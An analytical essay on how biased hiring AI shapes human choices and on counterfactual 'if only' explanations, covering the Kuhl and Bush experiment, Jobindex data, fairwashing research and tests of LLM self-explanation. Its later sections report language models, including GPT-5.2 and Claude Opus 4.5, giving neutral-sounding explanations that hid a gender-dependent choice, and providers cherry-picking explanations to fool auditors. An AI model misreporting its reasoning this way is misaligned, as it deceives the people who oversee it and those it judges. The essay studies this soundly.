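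*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* finds that people can learn biases from AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) similarly reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task.

How long carry-over lasts is unclear, because the unaided phase of the tissue experiments took place in the same session. How well the result applies to hiring is also uncertain, because a choice between two equally good candidates, unlike a tissue diagnosis, has no right answer to check against. That could make a learned bias more persistent in hiring, but the tissue experiments cannot test this.

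### Recruiters who can search for themselves

Data from real recruiters seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, a recommender system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could contact people from this list and then search for more, or skip the list and only search.

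Kaya and Bogers divided the contact rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 again means parity. To calculate the ratio for the AI alone, they assumed that if the recruiter contacted n people for a vacancy, Jobindex would have contacted its top n recommendations.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
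| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, found on the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The recruiters' selections were closer to parity than the AI's, and closest when the recruiters had used the AI's list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that human oversight can reduce bias and that recruiters and AI together do better than either alone.

The first of these findings is consistent with the résumé experiment, where people were also less extreme than the severely biased AI. They gave white candidates the majority in 90% of high-status rounds when the AI favoured those candidates in 100%. People can choose more fairly than a biased AI and still choose less fairly than they would have without it.

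The claim that recruiters did better with the list than without it is harder to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues, but it has weaker support. Recruiters chose whether to use the list for each vacancy, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so vacancies were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. The AI's top recommendations were slightly closer to parity for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which suggests that the two sets of vacancies differed from the start.

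Candidates whom recruiters took from the AI's list were further from parity than those whom other recruiters found without it (0.791 versus 0.813), as would be expected if the list swayed their choices. The improvement came from later searches, and Kaya and Bogers could not determine why. Participants in the résumé experiment could not search for more candidates. They had five candidates and four minutes, while a Jobindex recruiter viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people.

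The ratios also compare all the women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the vacancy, so a portal with many openings for electricians could have a ratio below 1 even if no recruiter treated equally qualified people differently. In the résumé experiment, by contrast, the candidates were about equally qualified by design.

Finally, Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they could not see that the AI's list contained too few women. They could only have guessed a candidate's gender from details such as past jobs. The participants in the résumé experiment could see signs of race on the résumés, but most still followed the severely biased AI.

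## The 2025 hiring experiment with "if only" explanations

Unlike the recruiters at Jobindex, participants in Kuhl and Bush's experiment could see the characteristic the AI discriminated on, gender, because every candidate came with a photograph. Four groups received biased hiring recommendations, two of them with "if only" explanations, and all four then chose candidates without the AI. The explanations made no clear difference to how often people followed the AI's recommendations. Once the AI was gone, people who had read no explanations leaned towards the gender it had favoured, while those who had read explanations leaned towards the other. This reversal is the main finding, but it rests on far fewer decisions than the size of the experiment suggests.

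### Sixty choices between two candidates

Participants played hiring managers at a large company and chose between two candidates 60 times. They decided on the first 20 pairs alone, on the next 20 with recommendations from an AI assistant, and on the last 20 alone again. The candidates were new each time.

Each profile listed whole-number scores from 2 to 10 for experience, education, references and soft skills, next to a professional headshot. Men's and women's scores came from the same distribution, with an average of 7. Only the photograph showed a candidate's gender. Kuhl and Bush generated the headshots with the image model Midjourney, asking for average-looking people in their thirties of European, African or East Asian descent.

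In each phase, 14 pairs had a man and a woman, and the other six had two men or two women. The "AI" was a simple rule that recommended the candidate with the higher total score if both had the same gender. In mixed pairs, it recommended the man in the male-biased version and the woman in the female-biased version. Half the participants with each version also saw an explanation under the recommendation, which made four groups.

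For each explanation, the program picked a feature on which the disadvantaged candidate scored lower. Suppose a man has 7 for experience, 8 for education, 6 for references and 6 for soft skills, and a woman has 9, 6, 8 and 7. The woman leads by 30 points to 27, but the male-biased version recommends the man. Education is the only feature on which she scored lower, so the explanation tells the participant that the AI would have recommended her if her education score had been higher. It doesn't mention gender, which decided the recommendation. Kuhl and Bush selected pairs in which the favoured candidate scored higher on at least one feature, so the program always had a feature to name.

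The researchers recruited 363 people through the research platform Prolific, with equal numbers of men and women and similar numbers of Black, white and East Asian participants. They excluded 69 for careless or contradictory answers, leaving 294.

The experiment's two main outcomes were the acceptance rate, which measures how far people followed the AI while they had it, and carry-over, which measures how far its influence lasted afterwards. These can differ because someone can follow an AI's advice without learning anything from it, or resist the advice and still absorb the pattern. The table lists both with the other results.

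| Outcome | When measured | People in the test | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Second phase | 206 | Not significant (p = .123) |
| Carry-over | Third phase compared with the first | 130 | Depended on the direction of the AI's bias (p = .003) |
| Trust in the AI | At the end | 294 | Not significant (p = .382) |
| Confidence in own decisions | After each phase | 294 | Not significant (p = .109) |

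### While people had the AI

The groups' average acceptance rates were between 63% and 75%. Explanations had no significant effect (F(1,202) = 2.393, p = .123), and people followed the male-biased and female-biased versions about equally often.

Whether these rates are high depends on which pairs they cover. Someone who ignored the AI and always chose the candidate with the higher total would have agreed with it in all six same-gender pairs and about half of the 14 mixed-gender pairs, or about 13 of 20 (65%). If the rates covered all 20 pairs, they would be poor evidence that the AI influenced anyone.

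They probably cover only pairs with equal totals. Kuhl and Bush describe 70% as the acceptance rate for comparable candidates, and the test's degrees of freedom also suggest this. The second number in the brackets after F is the number of people minus the number of groups, so 202 means the test included 206 people, not 294.

The missing 88 were most likely people who never saw a tie between a man and a woman while the AI was on. The gap between the two candidates' totals had a standard deviation of 5.01 points. If the gaps roughly followed a bell curve, about 8% of mixed pairs would be ties, and 69% of participants, or 202 of the 294, would see at least one tie in 14 mixed pairs. That is close to the actual 206.

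If the AI had no influence, people choosing between tied candidates would agree with it about half the time. A general preference for women would raise agreement with the female-biased version and lower it with the male-biased one, but would hardly change the average. Average agreement was 70%, so the AI did influence people's choices, though less than severely biased AI did in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

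Other research also finds that people follow gender-biased advice while they have it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* compared AI advice that reinforced gender stereotypes with advice that challenged them, first with 48 people per group and then with 96. Both times, decisions moved strongly towards the bias in the advice. The "reversal" in the title refers to people abandoning a stereotype because the AI's advice challenged it, whereas people in Kuhl and Bush's experiment moved away from the AI.

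The test found no significant difference between people with and without explanations, but this is weak evidence that explanations do not matter. Most people in the test had only one or two tied pairs, so each person's acceptance rate was very noisy. By a rough calculation, if explanations had raised or lowered acceptance by ten percentage points, the test would have missed it about half the time. The result is compatible with the small average effect that experiments on unbiased AI suggest, but also with a moderately large effect in either direction.

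Kuhl and Bush measured trust with nine statements, such as "I am wary of the AI Assistant". They expected explanations to increase trust, but found no significant change. Explanations could still have raised trust in some participants and lowered it in others without changing the average. In *Is This System Biased?*, Jussupow, Meza Martínez and colleagues (2021) found divided reactions when they assigned 339 people to a gender-biased loan system with explanations, a neutral system with explanations or a system without explanations. People with moderate or high awareness of gender stereotypes in society found the biased system untrustworthy, while those with low awareness trusted it because it was more transparent than the system without explanations.

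Confidence changed from phase to phase only among people given the male-biased AI. Kuhl and Bush suggest that recommendations in line with people's own biases may create false confidence, but one interaction with p = .015 among the 16 tests they report is weak evidence for this.

### Eight people mentioned the bias

At the end, participants could answer the question "Did you notice anything about the AI tool?" Only 8 of the 294 described any systematic bias, while 77 made general comments, for example that the AI was good, confusing or illogical, and 51 tried to work out its rule. Some of them thought it favoured education or soft skills, and others thought it favoured the candidate on the left. When asked what the experiment was about, five people correctly said it was about AI influencing gender bias.

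Kuhl and Bush conclude that the bias worked without people's awareness, so human oversight may fail to catch it. This is plausible, because the AI recommended the same gender in every mixed pair and people who were looking for a rule still came up with education. But 8 is a lower limit on how many people noticed. The question was optional and did not mention gender, and about a third of participants wrote nothing substantive. Someone might have noticed that the AI kept choosing men and thought it too obvious or too awkward to write down. A direct question at the end would have identified these people, but it would also have led some others to claim they had noticed.

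Kuhl and Bush also don't break the eight down by group, so the figure cannot show whether explanations made the bias easier or harder to see.

### After the AI was gone

To measure carry-over, Kuhl and Bush calculated a bias shift for each person:

bias shift = male bias in the third phase − male bias in the first phase

They used only pairs with equal totals, because a preference for the better-qualified candidate cannot affect those choices. If we take male bias to be the share of men among the chosen candidates, someone who chose the man in one of two tied pairs at the start and in both of two tied pairs at the end has a shift towards men of 100% − 50% = +50 points. A negative value is a shift towards women.

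Without explanations, people who used the male-biased version of the AI shifted towards men, and those who used the female-biased version shifted towards women. With explanations, both groups shifted in the opposite direction.

The evidence for this pattern is an interaction (F(1,126) = 9.343, p = .003), meaning that the effect of the AI's bias direction on later choices depended on whether people had read explanations. Averaged across people with and without explanations, the direction of the bias had no significant effect (F(1,126) = 0.782, p = .378). Kuhl and Bush had predicted that people would move towards the AI's bias in general, and had not listed a reversal among their hypotheses.

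The interaction also does not establish that anyone reversed, and Kuhl and Bush did not test whether any of the four groups' shifts differed from zero. The invented numbers below show why that matters. They give the average shift, in percentage points, towards the gender the AI favoured.

| What might have happened | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People adopt the bias, and explanations reverse it | +15 | −15 | 30 |
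| People adopt the bias, and explanations prevent this | +30 | 0 | 30 |
| Nobody adopts the bias, but explanations cause opposition | 0 | −30 | 30 |

All three rows would produce the same interaction, but they would give an employer quite different reasons to use or avoid explanations. In the second row, explanations solve the carry-over problem, and in the third they create a bias where there was none.

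The published statistics allow a rough check of the two halves separately. With two conditions on each side, F is the square of a t-value, so the interaction has a t of 3.06 and the average effect of the bias direction has a t of 0.88, plus or minus. If the four groups had been the same size, the difference between the male-biased and female-biased versions would have these t-values among people with explanations and people without, ignoring the sign:

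(3.06 + 0.88) / √2 = 2.79 and (3.06 − 0.88) / √2 = 1.54

The first corresponds to p ≈ .006 and the second to p ≈ .13, so only one half of the finding would be significant by itself. The F-values do not show which half, because squaring removes the sign. Either people without explanations adopted the bias, or people with explanations turned against it, but the experiment does not firmly support both.

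If only one of the two effects is real, adoption is more likely, because it also appeared in the tissue experiments and the reversal has no such precedent.

### One or two pairs per person

Only 130 of the 294 participants saw tied pairs in both the first and the third phase, so the analysis could include only them. (The text gives 31 people for the group with male-biased recommendations and explanations, but the table of participants gives 37. Only 37 fits the total of 130 and the degrees of freedom, so 31 is probably a slip.) When planning the study, Kuhl and Bush estimated that they would need 352 people to detect a small effect. With 130, a test of this kind would detect a small effect only about one time in five. A significant result from an experiment this small also tends to overstate the size of the effect, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

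The small number of choices per person is an even greater limitation. Kuhl and Bush tried to pair candidates with similar total scores, but the standard deviation of the differences was 5.01, barely below the roughly 5.4 that random pairing would have produced. In more than a third of pairs, one candidate was probably at least five points ahead. About 8% of mixed pairs were ties. People who saw any ties in a phase saw 1.6 on average, and more than half of them saw just one. By comparison, Vicente and Matute's first warning experiment gave each person five misleading samples in the unaided phase alone.

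A person with one tied pair in each phase can only have a shift of −100, 0 or +100 points. If that person has no gender preference and chooses at random, the shift will be −100 or +100 half the time. Averages over 31 or 37 such people vary a lot by chance. The interaction corresponds to a difference of roughly 33 percentage points between people with and without explanations. If about eight people who saw a single tied pair had chosen the other candidate, out of some 400 choices in total, the result would no longer have been significant.

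Chance in the first phase can also affect the results. Suppose the people who would later get male-biased recommendations with explanations happened to choose the man in 60% of their first tied pairs, although they had no real preference. In the third phase, they would probably choose the man about 50% of the time, and the measured shift would be 10 points towards women. Such random imbalances cancel out in large groups, but not reliably in groups of about 30.

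The result may still be real. A p-value as low as .003 would be unusual if explanations had no effect on carry-over, and it would just survive a simple correction for the paper's 16 tests. But the same experiment allows a much better analysis. All 294 participants chose between a man and a woman 14 times before they had the AI and 14 times afterwards, for a total of 8,232 choices. A statistical model that accounts for the difference in scores could use all of these choices. Kuhl and Bush have put their data online, so anyone can check whether the reversal holds up.

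### Were the groups comparable?

Kuhl and Bush describe the experiment as randomised, but they recruited the four groups in sequence and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier run. If each run had its own condition, people's groups depended on when they signed up rather than on chance. Gender and age did not differ significantly between the groups. Comparing each person with their own first phase also removes stable differences in how much people prefer men or women. This comparison doesn't remove differences in how people change during a session, which could arise if, for example, one run attracted more experienced participants who were quicker to guess what researchers want.

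Another worry is that the exclusions may have removed some careful participants with a moderate opinion of the AI. Of the 69 people excluded, 52 had given contradictory answers about whether the AI could do the task better or worse than a novice. Kuhl and Bush counted it as a contradiction if someone agreed with both statements or disagreed with both, but a person who thinks the AI is about as good as a novice should disagree with both.

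Participants also answered these questions after using the AI, so the explanations could have influenced who was excluded. The group with male-biased recommendations and explanations lost 9 of its 91 people, while the other groups each lost between 18 and 22. The difference could be due to chance, but it would be easy to repeat the analysis with everyone included.

### The missing comparison groups

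Nobody in the experiment made all 60 choices alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the effect that such a group would let researchers measure. They call it the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average outcome for people who had the algorithm until now and have just lost it − average outcome for people who never had it

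Here the outcome would be the share of men chosen in the third phase. The comparison matters because people may change over 60 choices for reasons unrelated to the AI. For instance, after seeing dozens of men next to women, many might suspect that the experiment is about sexism and start choosing more women. This shift across all groups would look like a reversal in the male-biased groups and adoption in the female-biased groups.

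Comparing the male-biased with the female-biased version removes any such drift that both share, so the interaction is more informative than testing each group against zero would have been. It still can't measure how far any one group ended up from where it would have been without AI.

The experiment also had no group that saw explanations from an unbiased AI. Jussupow and colleagues included such a group in their loan study. In the hiring experiment, this group would have shown whether reading 20 explanations changes how people choose between men and women even when the recommendations treat both alike.

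The experiment compared counterfactual explanations only with no explanation, so it can show that these particular explanations made a difference, but not that the "if only" form caused it. People who received explanations read an extra sentence for every pair, probably took longer, and learned that the AI used education or references. A feature attribution would have done all this too, and a plain sentence such as "Candidate A has more education" might have.

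### Reactance and other possible reasons

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have triggered reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to restrict their freedom to choose. People might feel more pressured when an AI recommends the man and also explains what is wrong with the woman, and they might choose differently to assert their independence.

The timing does not fit reactance well. The pressure was greatest while the AI was making recommendations, so people with explanations should have rejected more recommendations. They did not reject significantly more, and they did not trust the AI significantly less. A defender of reactance can reply that the acceptance test was too weak to rule out a moderate drop, and that some people comply under pressure and rebel once it is gone. Kuhl and Bush did not ask participants whether they felt pressured or annoyed, and they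 acknowledge that they did not investigate the mechanism.

They also mention that the explanations may have made people dimly aware of the bias, which people then overcorrected. This idea is easy to confuse with reactance, but reactance is a response to pressure rather than unfairness. An unbiased AI with equally insistent explanations should still cause reactance, but it would give people no bias to correct.

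People can respond to information about bias. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people make simulated parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions were significantly fairer with the charts than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with the same recommendations and no chart. In that study, however, participants were told outright that the AI might be biased, and the recommendations were balanced. Kuhl and Bush's explanations were about education and references, and almost nobody reported a gender bias. To correct for the bias, their participants would have had to sense a pattern they could not or did not describe.

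Perhaps people learned from the explanations to look at the scores. In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI interview with Ulrike Kuhl* (2023), Kuhl reports that players of the alien-feeding game gained more explicit knowledge of the underlying data when they saw upward counterfactuals. In the hiring experiment, people who read about education and references 20 times might have paid more attention to those features afterwards and less to the photographs. People without explanations had to find their own pattern in the recommendations, and the only one that worked in mixed pairs was gender. They could have learned it without being able to put it into words, much as people in the tissue experiments absorbed a slightly wrong rule.

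This explains why carry-over would disappear, but not why it would reverse. It is the simplest explanation if the second row of the invented table is correct.

The reversal could arise because the explanations always concerned the losing candidate. With the male-biased AI, participants read 14 times how a woman could have beaten a man, and never the reverse. This may have made the women seem like near-winners who deserved a chance. Researchers could test this by explaining the winner instead, for example with "If candidate A's education had been lower, I would not have recommended candidate A." The reversal should then shrink or disappear if it comes from sympathy for the near-winner, but remain if it comes from reactance, because the AI's recommendations would be just as forceful.

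People may also want to balance their choices. Someone who has just hired a long run of men may feel they should hire a woman next. The more balanced searches that Kaya and Bogers found don't support this explanation, because recruiters who cannot see gender can hardly balance it on purpose. In the hiring experiment, participants without explanations had hired a similar run of the favoured gender but did not compensate. Balancing would therefore explain the result only if the explanations made people keep count of the men and women they hired.

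Participants may also have found the explanations unconvincing, whether or not they were true. In the example above, the AI passes over a woman who is ahead on three of four features and gives her education as the reason. A few cases like that might persuade people that the AI's preferences were not worth learning from. But then trust and acceptance should also have fallen, and neither fell significantly.

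Kuhl and Bush announced further experiments with more obvious and more subtle biases, which would help to decide between these accounts. For example, if people correct for bias that they half notice, a more obvious bias should produce a stronger reversal. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published these experiments or an independent replication. In an experiment on rental bids, a racially biased price predictor produced no carry-over, so the bias that Kuhl and Bush's participants adopted when they saw no explanations may not occur in every task.

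## When the "if only" sentence is false or hides the bias

The "if only" sentence was false whenever a man and a woman competed in Kuhl and Bush's experiment. Participants could not discover this because they could not change a score and rerun the AI. A true sentence can also mislead if it correctly describes the effect of education but leaves out a penalty for being a woman.

### Anna and Ben

Suppose the male-biased version of the AI compares these two candidates:

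| | Experience | References | Soft skills | Education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 29 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 28 |

The AI recommends the man in every mixed pair, so it recommends Ben even though Anna is one point ahead. The explanation is about her education score, the only one lower than Ben's. Raising it to 10, the maximum, would give her 33 points to Ben's 28, but the AI would still recommend Ben, as it would after any other change to her scores.

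If Anna were a man, the AI would compare the totals, as it did in all same-gender pairs, and Anna would win. A search for an explanation would therefore have returned gender if it covered everything the system used, but would have found nothing if it covered only the four scores.

Kuhl and Bush wanted to isolate the effect of counterfactual explanations that current AI tools might generate automatically. But no tool that checks its counterfactuals would have generated these sentences for this AI, so the experiment tested plausible but false explanations. Those are worth testing because some real tools produce them, but people might react differently to true ones.

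Participants would have been most likely to notice the problem if they had seen a woman who equalled or beat the man on every feature and still lost. They never saw such a pair, because the program had to name a shortfall in every mixed pair. This also made the bias harder to spot for people who read no explanations, and may partly explain why only eight participants mentioned it.

### A true sentence that leaves out a deduction

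Now suppose a different system adds up the four scores and deducts 3 points from every woman. After the deduction, Anna has 26 points and Ben has 28. She needs three more to overtake him, since two would only give her a tie, so "If Anna's education had been 9, I would have recommended her" is true. But without the deduction, she would have won by 29 to 28.

The table compares the two systems, assuming that a tie is not enough for Anna.

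| Explanation | System that always picks the man | System that deducts 3 points from women |
|---|---|---|
| If Anna's education had been 8, I would have recommended her. | False | False |
| If Anna's education had been 9, I would have recommended her. | False | True |
| If Anna's education had been higher, I would have recommended her. | False | True for 9 or 10 |
| If Anna had been a man, I would have recommended her. | True | True |

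Readers can infer the deduction from the number 9. With an 8, Anna would match Ben on education and references and beat him on experience and soft skills. Any system that used only these four scores, and never counted a higher score against a candidate, would recommend her, however it weighted them. If she needs a 9, the system must be counting something else against her.

A reader who also knows that the system weights the four scores equally can even calculate the deduction. The 1 in the formula is there because Anna has to beat Ben, not just draw level:

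deduction = points Anna needs + her lead before the deduction − 1 = 3 + 1 − 1 = 3

The word "higher" hides all this. Most readers would think Anna lost because she fell short of Ben's 8. They would have no reason to suspect that an 8 would not have been enough.

Readers can't always detect the bias from the number. If the deduction were 2 points, Anna would need an 8. An unbiased system that counted education three times would give the same explanation, because Ben would lead 44 to 41 and a 7 would only tie the scores. The number is also informative only if it is the smallest that would change the recommendation. If an unbiased system printed 10 when 7 or 8 would have been enough, a careful reader might wrongly suspect it of bias.

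### Choosing which true sentence to show

"If Anna had been a man" and the sentence about a 9 for education are both true of the system with the deduction, and whoever runs the system can decide which one the recruiter reads. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a similar choice. Their fictional lender, Bob, tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, so by his own standard he should have given her the explanation about gender.

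Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's criterion. By this definition, the sentence about Anna's education may be acceptable. It changes one feature, as does the sentence about her gender, so if the criterion is the number of features changed, the two are tied and the provider can use any rule to choose between them. If the criterion also counts the size of each change, someone has to decide whether a change of gender is larger or smaller than three points of education. A provider could even look at the available explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the harmless one.

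An outside auditor would struggle to catch this. Hinns and colleagues trained a model on census data and generated ten counterfactuals for each person with DiCE, a common tool that, as used here, tries random changes until one works. They then simulated a dishonest provider who avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to prefer the smallest overall change, an auditor with full access to the code could see from ten cases that something was wrong. When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changed features, the first ten cases looked fine. The auditor would have had to check 100 cases to find eight in which a better explanation existed.

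The task is harder still if the auditor does not know which random starting values the provider used, because ordinary random variation can then hide the selection. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the search that avoided sensitive features produced explanations with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted search did.

Researchers worried about this kind of deception before anyone studied it in counterfactuals. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a machine-learning model respects some ethical value, and shows that it can be automated. The paper's program searched for short lists of simple rules that reproduced most of an unfair model's decisions but treated the groups more equally than the model did. A company could present such a list as a summary of how its model works. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*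 (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), the misleading summaries also fitted new cases and other models, which suggests that they would be difficult to detect.

In the same year, *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) extended the concern to counterfactuals. An auditor might check a lending model by asking whether rejected women have to change more than rejected men to get a loan. Slack and colleagues trained models that passed this test. But when they slightly altered the favoured group's data, the same explanation method found much easier routes to approval for that group, in some cases 20 times easier. The weakness lies in methods that improve the counterfactual step by step from the applicant's data, because a small change in the starting point can lead to a very different answer. Other methods may not have this weakness.

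*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a defence against fairwashing, a test that gave correct explanations higher scores than fairwashed ones when an earlier attack was repeated. But both the attack and the test concern feature attributions, so the result does not show whether anyone can reliably detect fairwashed counterfactuals.

All these examples involve someone who wants to deceive, but a well-meaning designer can produce the same result. Tools for recourse normally suggest only changes that people can make, because a job applicant cannot do much with "if you had been a man". This restriction is sensible for advising Anna, but it is harmful for checking the system. A tool that holds gender fixed will never mention it, so a recruiter who reads the output will learn only about Anna's education.

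*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant from another group that they would have got the loan if their income had been twice as high. As with Anna's 9, the size of the change may be a clue to the bias. But to notice it, the applicant would need to know what successful applicants earn, whereas a recruiter can see Ben's scores on the same screen.

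### Language models that explain themselves

A separate program generated the explanations discussed so far, but a language model can also write the "if only" sentence itself. That sentence isn't guaranteed to be true, so someone has to test it by giving the model the altered case and checking whether its answer changes.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built three small datasets in which the models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. The income data had only two features, with 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could ask each model about all 1,920 combinations and find exactly where its answer switched.

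The researchers then asked the models how each case would have to change for the models to give the opposite answer. In one condition any such change was acceptable, and in the other the models had to find the smallest one that would work. They tested every answer in a new conversation so that the model could not just stay consistent with what it had written before.

| Result | Any change | Smallest change requested |
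|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, income data, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Explanations that gave exactly the smallest change, all models and datasets | 3% | 15% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid explanations, income data | 16% | 2% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid explanations, house prices | 42% | 1% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid explanations, heart disease | 50% | 2% |

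The overshoot is how much further than necessary an explanation went, as a share of the greatest distance possible in the dataset. When any change was acceptable, the models made changes so large that they could hardly fail. When o3 was asked what would make a house expensive, 46% of its answers described the largest possible house, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. These answers are true but almost useless, since everyone knows that a huge house costs more.

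When the models had to find the smallest change that would alter the prediction, most of their answers on the income data changed too little to alter it. The few valid answers were close to the smallest change, probably because those cases were already near the point where the prediction switches.

Both errors would matter for Anna. Suppose a language model behaved like the system with the 3-point deduction. If it wrote that Anna needed a 10 for education, the sentence would be true, but a recruiter who knew that such models overshoot could not treat the 10 as a sign of bias. If it wrote that she needed an 8, the sentence would be false but would look fair, because 8 is Ben's score. Asking for a minimal explanation could therefore produce the most misleading sentence.

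Neither poor arithmetic nor inconsistent answers explain the failures. When the researchers asked the models which of four alternative houses was closest to the original, the reasoning models were right in at least 98% of cases and o3 in all of them, yet they did no better at explaining themselves. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under every wording.

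The models seem instead to have reasoned about where some other model's threshold might be. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found this kind of reasoning but no explicit attempt to predict what the model itself would decide about the altered house. Instructing the model to predict its own decisions raised the share of valid explanations only from 21% to 23%.

These models are old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have repeated this test on the newest ones. The closest newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which are also no longer recent. Each model had to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that its own classification of them would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and the success rate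 rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

That is more encouraging than the 2025 result, in which more capable models did not do clearly better. But a model can change its classification of a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", and nobody can calculate the smallest possible edit to free text, so success at this task does not show that a model could tell whether Anna needed an 8 or a 9.

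Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the main reason for their classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important. However, they changed the models' own classifications less often, so the explanations were less accurate about the models even though they looked more like human reasons.

Newer models' explanations do reveal something about how they decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and explained its answer in ordinary prose. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction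 errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

The two results are compatible. A model may be able to convey that education matters a great deal but not predict the exact score at which its answer would change. Knowing that education matters a great deal is enough for most purposes, but the deduction in Anna's case shows up only in the exact score.

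*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that such explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident when predicting a model's answers, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. The added confidence is a drawback when the explanation is wrong.

In the 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. One of these cases resembles Anna's. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, so its choice depended on gender rather than on the neutral-sounding principle it had given. Claude Opus 4.5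 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

This was one case, and the study does not suggest that models systematically hide the influence of gender. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when sex, race or age changed between the two questions than when it stayed the same, but they were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed. Most of the errors seem to occur because a complicated judgement is hard to describe. This is only partly reassuring for a recruiter, because explanations in hiring are likely to be about education and occupation.

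Models may also be able to learn to predict their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran thousands of experiments in which they edited a prompt and checked whether a model's behaviour changed. In one, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They then trained models to predict the results of such edits, and this also improved their predictions on kinds of prompts not used in training. So the failure in the 2025 tests is probably not permanent.

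Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit instead of asking for a prediction. An employer who doubts the sentence about Anna's education can likewise change her 6 to an 8 and see what happens, then restore the 6 and change her name to a man's.

### Which candidates language models favour

Researchers who audit hiring models make the second of these changes thousands of times. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs with a typically Black and a typically white name. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs with a man's and a woman's name. The table gives the differences in invitation rates, in percentage points, for five models.

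| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male applicants. None of the newer models did so to a statistically significant degree. Most favoured Black and female applicants, by up to 3.01 and 5.80 points respectively, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant preference by race or gender. Gao and colleagues may be right to describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the study. The models also had to answer in one word without reasoning first, and employers may not use them that way.

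These biases are far weaker than the one in Kuhl and Bush's experiment, where gender decided every mixed pair. In the race comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), inviting only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. "If you had had the other name, I would have invited you" is a valid counterfactual explanation for the rejected applicant in each of these pairs, but it would be false for the other 94% of pairs. An employer who reads one explanation at a time is therefore unlikely to come across the bias, even if every explanation is truthful. The 443 pairs also show that a model can favour white applicants on average and still reject some of them because of their names.

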